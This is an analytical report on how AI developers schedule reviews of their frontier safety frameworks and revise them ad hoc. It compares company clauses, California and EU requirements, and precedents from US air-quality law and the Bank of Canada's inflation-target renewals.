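# Scheduled review and ad hoc revision of AI developers' safety frameworks

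## Safety frameworks and the ways they are changed

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, but not everyday faults like wrong answers. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides the typical framework into four parts: how the developer identifies risks, how it gathers evidence about what a model can do, which safety measures it considers adequate for a given level of ability, and how it makes sure that it follows its own policy. A framework is a standing document, unlike a system card, which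 is a developer's report on one model.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. For example, OpenAI set a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk in version 2 of its framework, which is reproduced in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. A model crosses this threshold if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures the help against what the same novice could do with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found then does not cross the threshold.

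OpenAI promised not to release a model above that threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to apply suitable security controls while developing it. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at that level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

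The developer tests the model, compares the result with a threshold and, if the model reaches it, applies the safeguard or holds the model back. A developer can loosen or tighten any of these steps by changing a few words. In its biology rule, for example, OpenAI could redefine who counts as a novice, move the 2021 baseline, or replace "sufficiently minimize" with a firmer or vaguer phrase.

Safety frameworks do not all have the same parts. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included a statement about updating the framework. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but a European Union code of practice and a California law now attach duties to them.

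### Origin

Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR, with first suggesting such policies. Anthropic published its first, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) made a public commitment that would "evolve over time" but was also meant to set clear expectations and accountability from the outset.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it called a living document. The Beta differed from version 2. According to an earlier edition of METR's survey, OpenAI graded each model's risk from low to critical under the Beta and could release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described it as exploratory and expected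 it to "evolve significantly" as the company learned from using it. They promised to review it "periodically" but did not say how often.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them in full. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. If no mitigation could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they said so publicly and gave their reasons. Four more companies joined later.

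From the beginning, then, developers asked the public to rely on their frameworks and gave notice that they would rewrite them.

### Review and revision

A review checks whether the framework's thresholds still describe the real dangers, whether its tests still measure those dangers, and whether the developer has kept to its own rules. A revision changes the published text. Developers often use "update" for both, although either can happen without the other.

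| | The text changed | The text stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **A review took place** | *Reviewed and changed.* Outsiders see a new version. | *Reviewed and left alone.* Outsiders see nothing unless the developer announces the result. |
| **No scheduled review took place** | *Changed without a scheduled review.* Outsiders see a new version. | *Neither.* Outsiders see nothing. |

According to Anthropic's version log (2026), the company revised its policy in October 2024 after reviewing the first year and listing where it had fallen short of the letter of its rules. In April 2026 it reworded its threshold for automated AI research because readers had found the wording in the version issued five weeks earlier unclear. The log records no scheduled review behind that change.

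An unchanged framework doesn't show whether its developer has reviewed it. Microsoft promises an "explicit discussion" every six months of how its framework might need to improve, but that discussion can end without any change to the text. In the preprint *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found more than one labelled version for only seven of them. The other five developers may have reviewed their frameworks several times, or not at all since publication.

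Revisions can also go unnoticed. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a changed one without giving it a new identifier, and two of the nine made material changes. These count as revisions even without a new version number. When a developer announces a revision, it publishes what can be called a revision account, such as a changelog or a blog post. The most complete form is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change of wording.

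A developer's senior executives or board usually approve changes to its safety framework. Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

### Fixed cycles, ad hoc revision and triggers

Under a **fixed cycle**, a developer commits to reviewing its framework by a stated date or at a stated interval. OpenAI, for instance, promised in version 2 of its framework to review it at least once a year. This commitment requires the company to review the text on time, but not to change it.

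**Ad hoc revision** happens when leadership chooses to revise a framework without a date or event that requires it. Meta's first framework allowed this, since the company wrote only that it expected to update the document in future.

The remaining pattern relies on **triggers**. A trigger is an event that the developer names in advance, such as a serious incident or a jump in capability, and that obliges it to hold a review. If a company revises its policy after an accident that it had not named as a trigger, the revision is ad hoc, however good the reason.

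Triggers also vary in how much judgement they require. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, promised to add a more advanced threshold to its framework once a model reached an existing one, which testing can establish. Google DeepMind promised an early update if it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that its framework was no longer adequate. Somebody at the company has to decide whether the grounds are reasonable, so a trigger of this kind is close to ad hoc revision.

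These patterns can coexist in one document. Google DeepMind, for example, combined its early-update promise with a yearly one. None of the update clauses that METR collected bars a company from changing its framework between review dates, so leadership can revise it at any time under all three patterns. The patterns differ in what obliges a company to re-examine its framework when it might prefer not to.

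### Lessons learned and opportunistic loosening

Loosening means weakening or removing a commitment, whatever the reason. Some loosening is sensible, because developers wrote the first frameworks before anyone had worked under one, and some of their tests, intervals and thresholds were probably poorly chosen. Loosening is opportunistic when a developer weakens or removes a commitment because it has become burdensome to keep, without evidence that the commitment was a mistake. Revisions are hard to judge because a developer that has learned a lesson and one that is loosening opportunistically can write exactly the same words.

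Suppose a developer's framework says, "We will run our full biological-risk tests on our most capable model at least every two months." A year later, the developer changes "two months" to "four months". If better tools and methods gradually make the model more capable, and it crosses the threshold the day after a test, the developer would find out within about two months under the old clause but might take four under the new one. If the crossing is equally likely to fall on any day, the average delay doubles from one month to two.

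One possible explanation for the change is that each round of tests took specialists six weeks, so they were starting the next round before they had understood the last. They skimped on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts to find the most a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The developer concluded that three thorough rounds a year would catch more than six hurried ones, and added a quick automated check every week to catch any sudden jump in capability between rounds.

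Suppose instead that the developer planned a launch for March. The December tests had come close to the threshold, and the next round was due in February. A result above the threshold would have meant months of extra work on safeguards while a competitor sold a similar product. In January, leadership doubled the interval between tests, which moved the next round to April, and the developer launched as planned, relying on the December results.

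The published clause is identical in both histories, and the announcement might be too. The developer could say "We have extended the interval to allow for more thorough testing" honestly in the first history and as an excuse in the second. Most of the evidence that would distinguish them is internal to the company, such as whether the testers complained before anybody had set a launch date, or whether haste really had harmed earlier results. An outsider may be able to see whether the developer replaced the lost tests and whether the new interval took effect just before a release. Even then, the motives can be mixed. The tests may have been poor for a year, and leadership may have acted only when the launch made the old schedule inconvenient.

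Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024. It had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and explained the change, which is some evidence that it had learned something. But outsiders can't check its claim that the deadline was harming the tests. Anthropic said the three-day delay had improved the evaluations, which supports allowing some slack more clearly than it supports adding three months.

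Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the work, and some of the new wording was less specific or less binding than the old. Stelling, Murray and colleagues concluded that without changelogs and reasons, outside observers cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening. They added that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public document, or do the opposite, so even a correct reading of the text could mislead readers about what the company does.

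Counting changes does not solve this problem. Zhu classed three quarters of the traced changes as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment, but did so by comparing texts and drew no conclusion about intent. A revision account gives readers more information, but the developer writes it.

The date of a revision is often easier to establish than the motive. In the invented case, a reader who learned that leadership had reopened the clause in January, two months before a launch, would have some reason to be suspicious. The reader would have less reason if the company had announced a January review a year earlier.

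## What the frameworks and the laws say about review

Outsiders can use a review date to judge a revision only if the developer has committed to that date. OpenAI and Microsoft have each promised to review their frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic has set no interval for reviewing its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it has taken on several recurring duties that are easy to mistake for such a review. California and the European Union now expect yearly reviews from the developers they cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second framework for legal purposes, so the yearly duty may not apply to the document that sets out the company's own safety rules.

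### What the developers have promised

Three documents show how much the review clauses differ. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* cited here took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties.

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
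|---|---|---|---|
| **Interval** | None | At least once a year | At least once every 12 months |
| **Other prompts for a change** | A designated officer proposes updates "as needed" | OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached "Critical" | The legal team weighs factors such as new capabilities and industry incidents |
| **Who handles changes** | The chief executive and the designated officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | An internal advisory group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can reverse the decision | The legal team oversees updates; a board committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland see material ones |
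| **What the company must publish** | The new text by its effective date, with a record of the differences | The update clause contains no publication duty | A changelog with reasons, within 30 days of a material update |

Anthropic could go two years without anyone there proposing an update and still comply with its policy. Its commitments on disclosure are stricter. Outsiders should learn of every revision by the day it takes effect, but Anthropic need not disclose changes it considered and rejected.

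OpenAI does not have to announce a yearly review of the Preparedness Framework if the review leaves the text unchanged. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risk before launches, examines proposed changes to the framework, but the chief executive or a delegate can decide without the group. The same person therefore decides whether to launch a model and whether to change the rules for launching it, unless the board steps in. Anthropic's chief executive also takes part in launch decisions but needs the board's approval to change the company's safety policy.

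OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. This is close to a trigger, but "expect" is weaker than a promise, and OpenAI did not say what the update would have to cover. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the yearly clause may change too.

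In February 2026, Microsoft replaced the six-month interval in its first framework with a promise of an "explicit discussion" of possible improvements at least every twelve months. When METR surveyed the frameworks in December 2025, Google DeepMind's had a commitment to yearly review and a clause on early updates. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 in April 2026, which includes a list of past changes.

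Meta, xAI and Naver also replaced their frameworks between April and July 2026. Zhu found that Meta attached an itemised changelog, Naver described its changes in prose, and xAI published no account of its changes. When Zhu assembled his collection in September 2026, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA still had only their February 2025 versions, and Magic had only its July 2024 version. What those five companies first wrote about updating, including G42's trigger, therefore still applied.

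### Companies with two frameworks

When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks overlap heavily. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework's middle tier for biological and chemical risk covers the same help to novices as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, measured against the same 2021 baseline.

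OpenAI has promised to review both documents every year. The review of the Preparedness Framework is meant to ensure that it remains sufficient for managing severe risks, while the review of the newer document must assess whether it is adequate and whether the company's list of reasons for updating it still makes sense. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the newer document, and the legal team decides which are needed. That arrangement suits a document written to satisfy regulators, but it gives less assurance that the people who run the tests will use the yearly assessment to ask whether a threshold is set correctly.

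OpenAI lists factors that bear on the assessment: changes in law, changes in what models can do, new safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and new standards. These could be triggers for an early assessment, or they could equally be matters that the legal team will consider at the yearly one. OpenAI does not say how large a jump in capability, or how serious an incident, would require it to start an assessment early. Unless OpenAI settles the point, an outsider could not show that the company had missed an early review.

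Anthropic has divided its commitments in a similar way. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it says it will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy. It published the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Zhu reports that in this document Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, in wording that closely follows California's.

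A change to the voluntary policy can carry over into the legal document. Anthropic revised the policy on 8 July 2026, and on 24 July it revised the compliance framework's threshold for automated AI research to match. A reviewer could therefore find that the compliance framework agrees with the policy without ever asking whether the policy's threshold is sensible.

### Recurring duties that resemble a review

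Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models in use on a date no more than thirty days before publication. Anthropic must present the evidence about what those models can do, describe its safeguards, say whether it believes the models have crossed its thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also report where its safeguards have differed from its previous description of them.

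Some events require Anthropic to publish an analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Another is a finding that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those already analysed. Anthropic then has thirty days to publish. These triggers require the company to examine a model, but not to revise its policy.

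Suppose Anthropic had set its biological risk threshold too high, so that a model could give a dangerous amount of help without crossing it. A Risk Report could accurately record that every model was below the threshold. The staff writing it might notice the problem, especially because they must explain how they chose which threats to assess. But Anthropic's clause on policy changes does not require anyone to reconsider the threshold when a Risk Report gives reason to doubt it.

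Outside reviewers would not necessarily review Anthropic's policy itself. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in other cases. The reviewers assess the report's reasoning, evidence and redactions. They may also recommend ways to reduce risk, and a recommendation could concern the policy.

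Anthropic also commissions a third-party review roughly once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so this is not a review of the framework itself. In the example above, a company that ran every required test on time but applied the wrong threshold each time would pass. Anthropic's regular internal review also looks at how it has implemented the policy.

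Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a published list of goals for improving its safeguards. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it, and it keeps old roadmaps online so readers can compare them. But it describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and it makes no equivalent promise in its clause on changing the policy itself.

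Every six months, OpenAI must decide whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, a duty easily confused with reviewing its framework. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code. It may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. It can satisfy this duty by repairing the failed safeguard, though the failure might well lead somebody to question the framework.

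### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, review it at least once a year and update it as appropriate. They must also describe the criteria that trigger updates. If a developer makes a material modification, it has thirty days to publish the new text and a justification.

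The state therefore requires a fixed cycle and lets each company choose its own triggers. Companies must disclose these triggers, but outsiders can hold a company to them only if they are specific. For example, "We will review the framework after any incident that we must report to the state" would give outsiders an event to watch for, unlike "We will consider relevant developments."

The Act does not define a review, so a company could commission months of work from its testing teams or hold one meeting at which senior staff agree that the text is still suitable. The Act also does not define a "material modification", as Zhu points out, so the company makes the first judgement about whether it must publish a justification. A review that ends with no modification does not trigger the thirty-day duty, so there may be no public record of it.

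How far apart two reviews can be depends on when the twelve months start. OpenAI counts them from the dates the legal requirements took effect, which for California would make its first assessment due by the start of January 2027. If OpenAI finished one assessment in June 2026 and the next in December 2027, it would have completed one in each twelve-month period since the Act took effect, but eighteen months apart. If the twelve months restarted after each assessment, the second would be due in June 2027. OpenAI's wording does not clearly rule out the longer gap, and the phrase "at least once a year" in the Preparedness Framework could also be read to allow it.

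The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can face one for not following its own published framework, so a yearly review promised in that framework can itself become enforceable. OpenAI has identified the Frontier Governance Framework as the one it publishes under the Act. If OpenAI carried out the yearly assessment of that document but skipped the yearly review of its Preparedness Framework, it would have broken a public promise, but the state would probably find it harder to show a breach of the Act.

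### The European Union and New York

Companies sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and explain how and why the text changed in a changelog for each update. They must also send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models.

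OpenAI's account of how it will comply makes the European review more specific than the Californian one. OpenAI will judge whether its framework is adequate and also look for instances in which the company did not follow it. If it finds any, it will draw up and carry out a remediation plan and update the framework as appropriate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the question of adequacy from that of compliance. Considering them together is useful because repeated breaches may result from careless staff or from an unworkable rule.

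The changelog and the five-day deadline apply only to updates, so a signatory that assesses its framework and leaves it unchanged has no changelog to write and no new text to send to the AI Office under that deadline. When a signatory changes its framework, the AI Office receives each version and can compare them even if the changelog is vague. Californians have to rely on the company's justification or find an old copy of the framework.

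Because signing is voluntary, missing an assessment is not in itself an offence. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. A signatory that neglected its assessments would have a weaker claim to be meeting those duties, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act to impose a fine.

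New York's RAISE Act, a state law covering the same class of models, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to carry out a review under it.

A legal minimum can also influence companies that had promised more. When Microsoft lengthened its review interval from six months to twelve, it described the change in its changelog as aligning its update schedule with "regulatory obligations". Zhu counted this as a weakening and noted that Microsoft did not say in the entry whether reviews would become more or less frequent. Neither the Californian law nor the European code prevents a company from reviewing its framework more than once a year, so Microsoft could have kept the six-month interval and complied with both.

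## The case for review on a fixed cycle

Microsoft's move from two reviews a year to one matters only if scheduled reviews do some good. The first argument for them is that, without a set date, senior staff at an AI developer will probably leave the safety framework alone until something goes wrong or one of its rules gets in their way. They have launches, hiring and customers to deal with, nobody is waiting for them to reread the framework, and a threshold that is too high causes no trouble on an ordinary working day.

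If a developer reviews its safety framework only when a rule obstructs its plans, it will discuss that rule with a launch at stake. A review date set a year in advance will coincide with a launch only by chance, so the people at the meeting are more likely to ask whether the rule is right than how to get around it.

A known date also helps outsiders. Researchers, journalists and officials can't watch every developer's website all year, but they can send in criticisms in January if they know a review is due in March. They can set aside time to compare the old text with the new one, and if March passes without news, they can ask why.

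Once outsiders expect a company to revise its framework in March, a change in October stands out, and they will want to know the reason for it. The company may have an excellent one, such as a danger its testers have just discovered. Under ad hoc revision, the timing of the same change would not stand out. The developers' update clauses don't forbid off-cycle changes, so a fixed cycle restrains a company only to the extent that outsiders notice such changes and think worse of the company for them.

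### Promises that become tempting to break

A promise can be sensible to make but tempting to break later, a problem economists call time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere and the government would never have to refuse anyone. But once a town stands on the plain, it makes sense to protect it. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then pays for the dams. It would have done better to pass a law against building there.

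The government wants the same thing throughout, and each of its decisions is the best one available at the time. But people choose where to live by predicting what the government will do later. When it decides about the dams, the government takes the houses as given and ignores that people built them there because they predicted its decision.

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment drops below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected:

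unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive constant. If λ is 0.5 and everyone expects stable prices, a central bank that produces 4 percent inflation cuts unemployment by two percentage points. But people who understand the bank's temptation will come to expect the 4 percent, and the term in brackets then falls to zero. Unemployment returns to its natural rate, while inflation stays at 4 percent. A bank that couldn't give in to the temptation would have had the same unemployment with stable prices.

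A safety framework can create a similar temptation. The developer benefits from its promises when other people act on them. Legislators may decide that a strict law is unnecessary, researchers may take jobs at the company, and a rival may hold back a risky model. By then the developer has already gained much of what the promise could bring, but it still has the burden of keeping it. If everyone expects the company to give in to the temptation at that point, they will trust the promise less from the start. That hurts a developer that means to keep its word, because it has no easy way to prove that it will.

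The comparison is imperfect. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who wants what the public wants, whereas a developer also wants revenue and so has an extra motive to break its promise. They also did not recommend regular reviews. They favoured simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and arrangements that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

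A yearly review is a much weaker restraint, since the company can still change the text between reviews. A developer could adopt the delay itself by promising that no loosening will take effect until six months after it is announced. That would remove most of the benefit of loosening a rule for an imminent launch. Anthropic, by contrast, only has to publish a new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

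### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has promised to run a long set of tests before every launch, and a competitor's new product makes the promise expensive. If the developer keeps the promise until the next review, it will lose 5 units of business. Loosening the promise will do 3 units of damage to its reputation, once. Loosening it between reviews will also arouse suspicion, which does another 4 units of damage, for a total of 7.

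A developer that revises ad hoc compares 3 with 5 and loosens its safety framework at once, even if the competitor's product would have failed two months later. A developer on a fixed cycle compares 7 with 5 and waits.

| | **Ad hoc revision** | **Fixed cycle** |
|---|---|---|
| **The pressure passes before the review** | The developer loosens at once (3 is less than 5). | The developer waits (5 is less than 7). At the review it has no reason to loosen, and the commitment survives. |
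| **The pressure lasts** | The developer loosens at once (3 is less than 5). | The developer waits, then loosens at the review, when doing so costs 3 and another year of keeping the promise would cost 5. |

If the pressure lasts, the cycle only postpones the loosening, although the delay gives outsiders some time to object. The example also depends on the tests being worth running. If they were useless, the cycle would delay fixing a mistake.

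The result depends on the extra cost of acting off-cycle. Unless that cost is more than 2, the gap between 3 and 5, the developer will loosen immediately under either pattern. If outsiders don't notice the change, the extra cost is zero. Strong enough pressure also stops the cycle from preventing changes between reviews. If keeping the promise cost 8, the developer would accept the cost of 7 and loosen before the next review.

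Foresight also weakens the restraint. A developer that is certain the pressure will last can expect to lose 5 by waiting and another 3 by loosening at the review, for a total of 8, so it does better to loosen now and lose 7. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the developer puts the chance of lasting pressure below two in three. The cycle also gives no protection against a brief pressure that arrives in the month of the review, because the developer can then loosen and lose only 3.

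Critics of fixed cycles can object that a scheduled review gives developers a routine occasion to loosen their commitments. Suppose the pressure to loosen a commitment is mild, so that keeping it does a developer 2 units of harm a year, while loosening it ad hoc would do 3. A developer that revises ad hoc keeps the commitment. But if readers come to regard changes made at a review as housekeeping, loosening it there does only 1 unit of harm, so a developer on a cycle waits for the review and loosens it. The cycle then leads to the loss of a commitment that ad hoc revision would have preserved, and the same could happen to another commitment the following year. The best protection is to demand the same explanation for a change made at a review as for one made at any other time.

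### Air quality standards in the United States

Reviews on a legal timetable are much older in environmental law than in AI. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common air pollutants. It must review each limit at least every five years but has to revise it only if appropriate. The limits affect whether companies can build or expand plants, so a great deal of money depends on the result of each review.

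The law firm Jenner & Block set out the position in *NAAQS* in April 2026. Each due date below is five years after the last completed review.

| Pollutant | Last review completed | Result | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 2024 | Limit tightened | 2029 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2015 limit kept | 2025 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2019 | 2010 limit kept | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2010 limit kept | 2023 |
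| Lead | 2016 | 2008 limit kept | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 1971 limit kept | 2016 |

Five of the six reviews were overdue. The review of the carbon monoxide limit was about ten years late, and the EPA has reviewed that limit only three times since 1971. So even a deadline in federal law has not reliably made the agency's leaders pay attention.

Environmental and health groups have often responded by suing. Earthjustice sued on behalf of four organisations over a late ozone review during the Obama administration. The Center for Biological Diversity (2022) and other groups sued over late reviews of the secondary standards for three kinds of pollutant. Secondary standards protect things other than human health. Courthouse News' *Clean Air Act* records another suit by the center, over sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. In October 2011, campaign groups also gave the EPA formal notice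 that they intended to sue over fine particles.

A missed deadline gives the groups good grounds for a lawsuit. They need to show only that the agency had to review the limit by a certain day and did not, without persuading a judge that the limit is wrong. The judge can then set a new deadline and leave the science to the agency, which is what the groups asked for in the ozone case.

Court action can still be slow. According to the groups' statement, which Common Dreams (2011) published, in 2006 the EPA kept its 1997 annual limit for fine particles against the recommendations of its scientific advisers. A 2009 court ruling required it to reconsider the limits, but by November 2011 it had not done so and had missed another five-year deadline. The agency set new standards for fine particles in 2012 and for ozone in 2015, though the dates alone do not prove that legal pressure was the cause.

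In April 2026, nobody was suing over any of the five overdue reviews. Environmental groups had usually enforced the deadlines, but according to Jenner & Block, they expected to dislike the outcome of a review under the current Trump administration, which could loosen the limits, and preferred to leave the old ones in place. Similarly, critics of an AI developer may be relieved when it forgets its annual review if they believe its leadership wants weaker rules.

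The EPA has also tried to loosen a limit without waiting for a review, which a fixed timetable does not prevent. It tightened the limit for fine particles in February 2024, and several states challenged the change in court. After the change of administration, the agency stopped defending the new limit and asked the court to strike it down, which would bring back the 2012 standard.

Reviews can also become a ritual, in which an organisation meets its deadline without seriously reconsidering anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) reports that in 2018 the EPA announced steps to speed up its reviews and at the same time disbanded a panel of scientists that had advised its staff on a particular pollutant. The agency finished its ozone review in 2020, a little over five years after the previous revision, and left the limit unchanged. It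 also kept its limits for fine particles that year, then tightened them less than four years later under a different president. The later decision doesn't prove that the 2020 review was careless, but someone who checked only the dates would have found the agency fairly punctual in 2020 and missed the loss of scientific advice.

Some critics think the deadlines themselves do harm. Yeatman (2014) argued that Congress set the Clean Air Act's deadlines to gain more control over the EPA but lost control as a result. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* explains one way this could happen. When the agency misses deadlines, activists can sue it and help set its priorities through a settlement. Yeatman and the Institute both oppose the agency's approach, but the problem they describe applies to any organisation with more deadlines than it can meet. It has to miss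 some, and whoever complains most effectively may end up choosing which.

### Central banks

The Bank of Canada has reviewed its framework more punctually. It announced its first inflation target in 1991 and adopted a five-year review cycle in 2001 (Fuhrer, Rosengren and colleagues, 2018, *Should the Federal Reserve Regularly Evaluate Its Monetary Policy Framework?*). At the end of each cycle, the bank and the federal government sign a new agreement. They have kept the target at 2 percent, the midpoint of a 1 to 3 percent range.

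In 2022, inflation in Canada reached about 8 percent, the highest in nearly forty years. The Bank of Canada had renewed its inflation-target agreement in December 2021, and the next renewal was not due until 2026. The bank kept its target and raised interest rates rather than seek a higher target to spare borrowers some of the increase. Inflation later fell below 2 percent. In a speech covered by Global News (*Global economic shocks 'likely to be larger, more frequent,' BoC's Macklem says*), the bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, said that after 25 years of the target, Canadians expected the bank to bring inflation back down.

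The episode resembles the passing pressure in the worked example, since the problem had eased by the next review. But it doesn't show how much the review schedule helped keep the target in place. The bank could not have changed the target without the government's agreement, and might well have defended it even without a review date.

The next renewal also came at an awkward time. Lord (2026) reported in *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* that inflation was 3.1 percent in September 2026, just above the top of the range, and that the bank had raised its interest rate eight days before the announcement. The scheduled renewal gave the bank and the government a chance to loosen the target when it was hard to meet, but they kept it for another five years.

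However, in August 2025, more than a year before the renewal, Macklem said that the review would not consider the 2 percent target, according to CP24 (2025). This could mean that the review is partly a ritual, because the most important number in the framework was never up for discussion. It could also be a sensible precaution. People plan their wages, rents and loans around the target, and a public debate about raising it could lead them to expect higher inflation before anyone had made a decision.

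The review examined how to respond to more frequent supply disruptions, how to measure underlying inflation, and how housing costs and monetary policy affect each other. Libnanews reported in *Canada* that the bank launched a public dashboard of price indicators and concluded that it might need to act sooner when a disruption threatened to last. The bank changed how it would pursue its inflation target but kept the target itself. An AI developer could likewise use a review to improve its tests without changing a threshold.

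Canada also relaxed its inflation commitment a little at the 2021 renewal. The government formally allowed the bank to overshoot the target moderately to support employment, as The Star reported in *Bank of Canada renews 2% inflation target* (2021). The bank and the government made this change on the scheduled date and in a published agreement, so people who cared about inflation knew when to look and what to read.

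The known date has made outside criticism easier to organise, because the bank can plan a long consultation, which would be impossible before a revision decided at short notice. For the 2026 renewal, it began consulting two years ahead, in November 2024. Its report, *Stakeholder views on the 2026 monetary policy framework renewal*, describes 16 meetings that month with 30 participants, among them academics, unions and business groups. Their advice helped the bank choose its research questions. The bank held a second series of meetings between September 2025 and February 2026 to hear reactions to the research themes.

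Fuhrer and colleagues, all officials of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that the US Federal Reserve had changed its monetary policy framework often but sometimes far too slowly. It kept to the gold standard too long during the Great Depression, and it took more than a decade to deal with the rising inflation of the 1970s. They point out that Federal Reserve staff routinely study the indicators that might prompt a change, so change may have come late because leaders had no set occasion on which they had to decide. Fuhrer and colleagues therefore recommended a review at a fixed interval, with an escape clause for emergencies, and suggested Canada's five-year interval as a starting point.

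The Federal Reserve already had a yearly review when Fuhrer and colleagues wrote. Each January its policy committee approved a statement of its goals and strategy. But the committee spent little time on the review, the questions were usually narrow, and members had never discussed an alternative framework in depth and voted on it. Fuhrer and colleagues wanted a less frequent and more thorough review, with outside research and a public conference. It would assess whether the framework showed signs of strain, whether the committee had departed from it and why, and whether monetary policy had contributed to any unusual economic losses.

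AI developers' annual reviews of their safety frameworks could easily achieve little. A company can avoid this by deciding beforehand which questions each review must answer, such as whether it departed from its framework that year and, if so, why.

Fuhrer and colleagues expected only a modest improvement. They based this on their reading of American history and did not compare central banks that had review cycles with those that did not. They also saw a risk that the mere existence of a review might lead investors to think the inflation goal was easier to change. Jean Boivin, an economist who had worked on the Bank of Canada's 2011 renewal, replied in a published comment that this worry was overstated, because the Federal Reserve changed its framework anyway and investors already had to allow for that.

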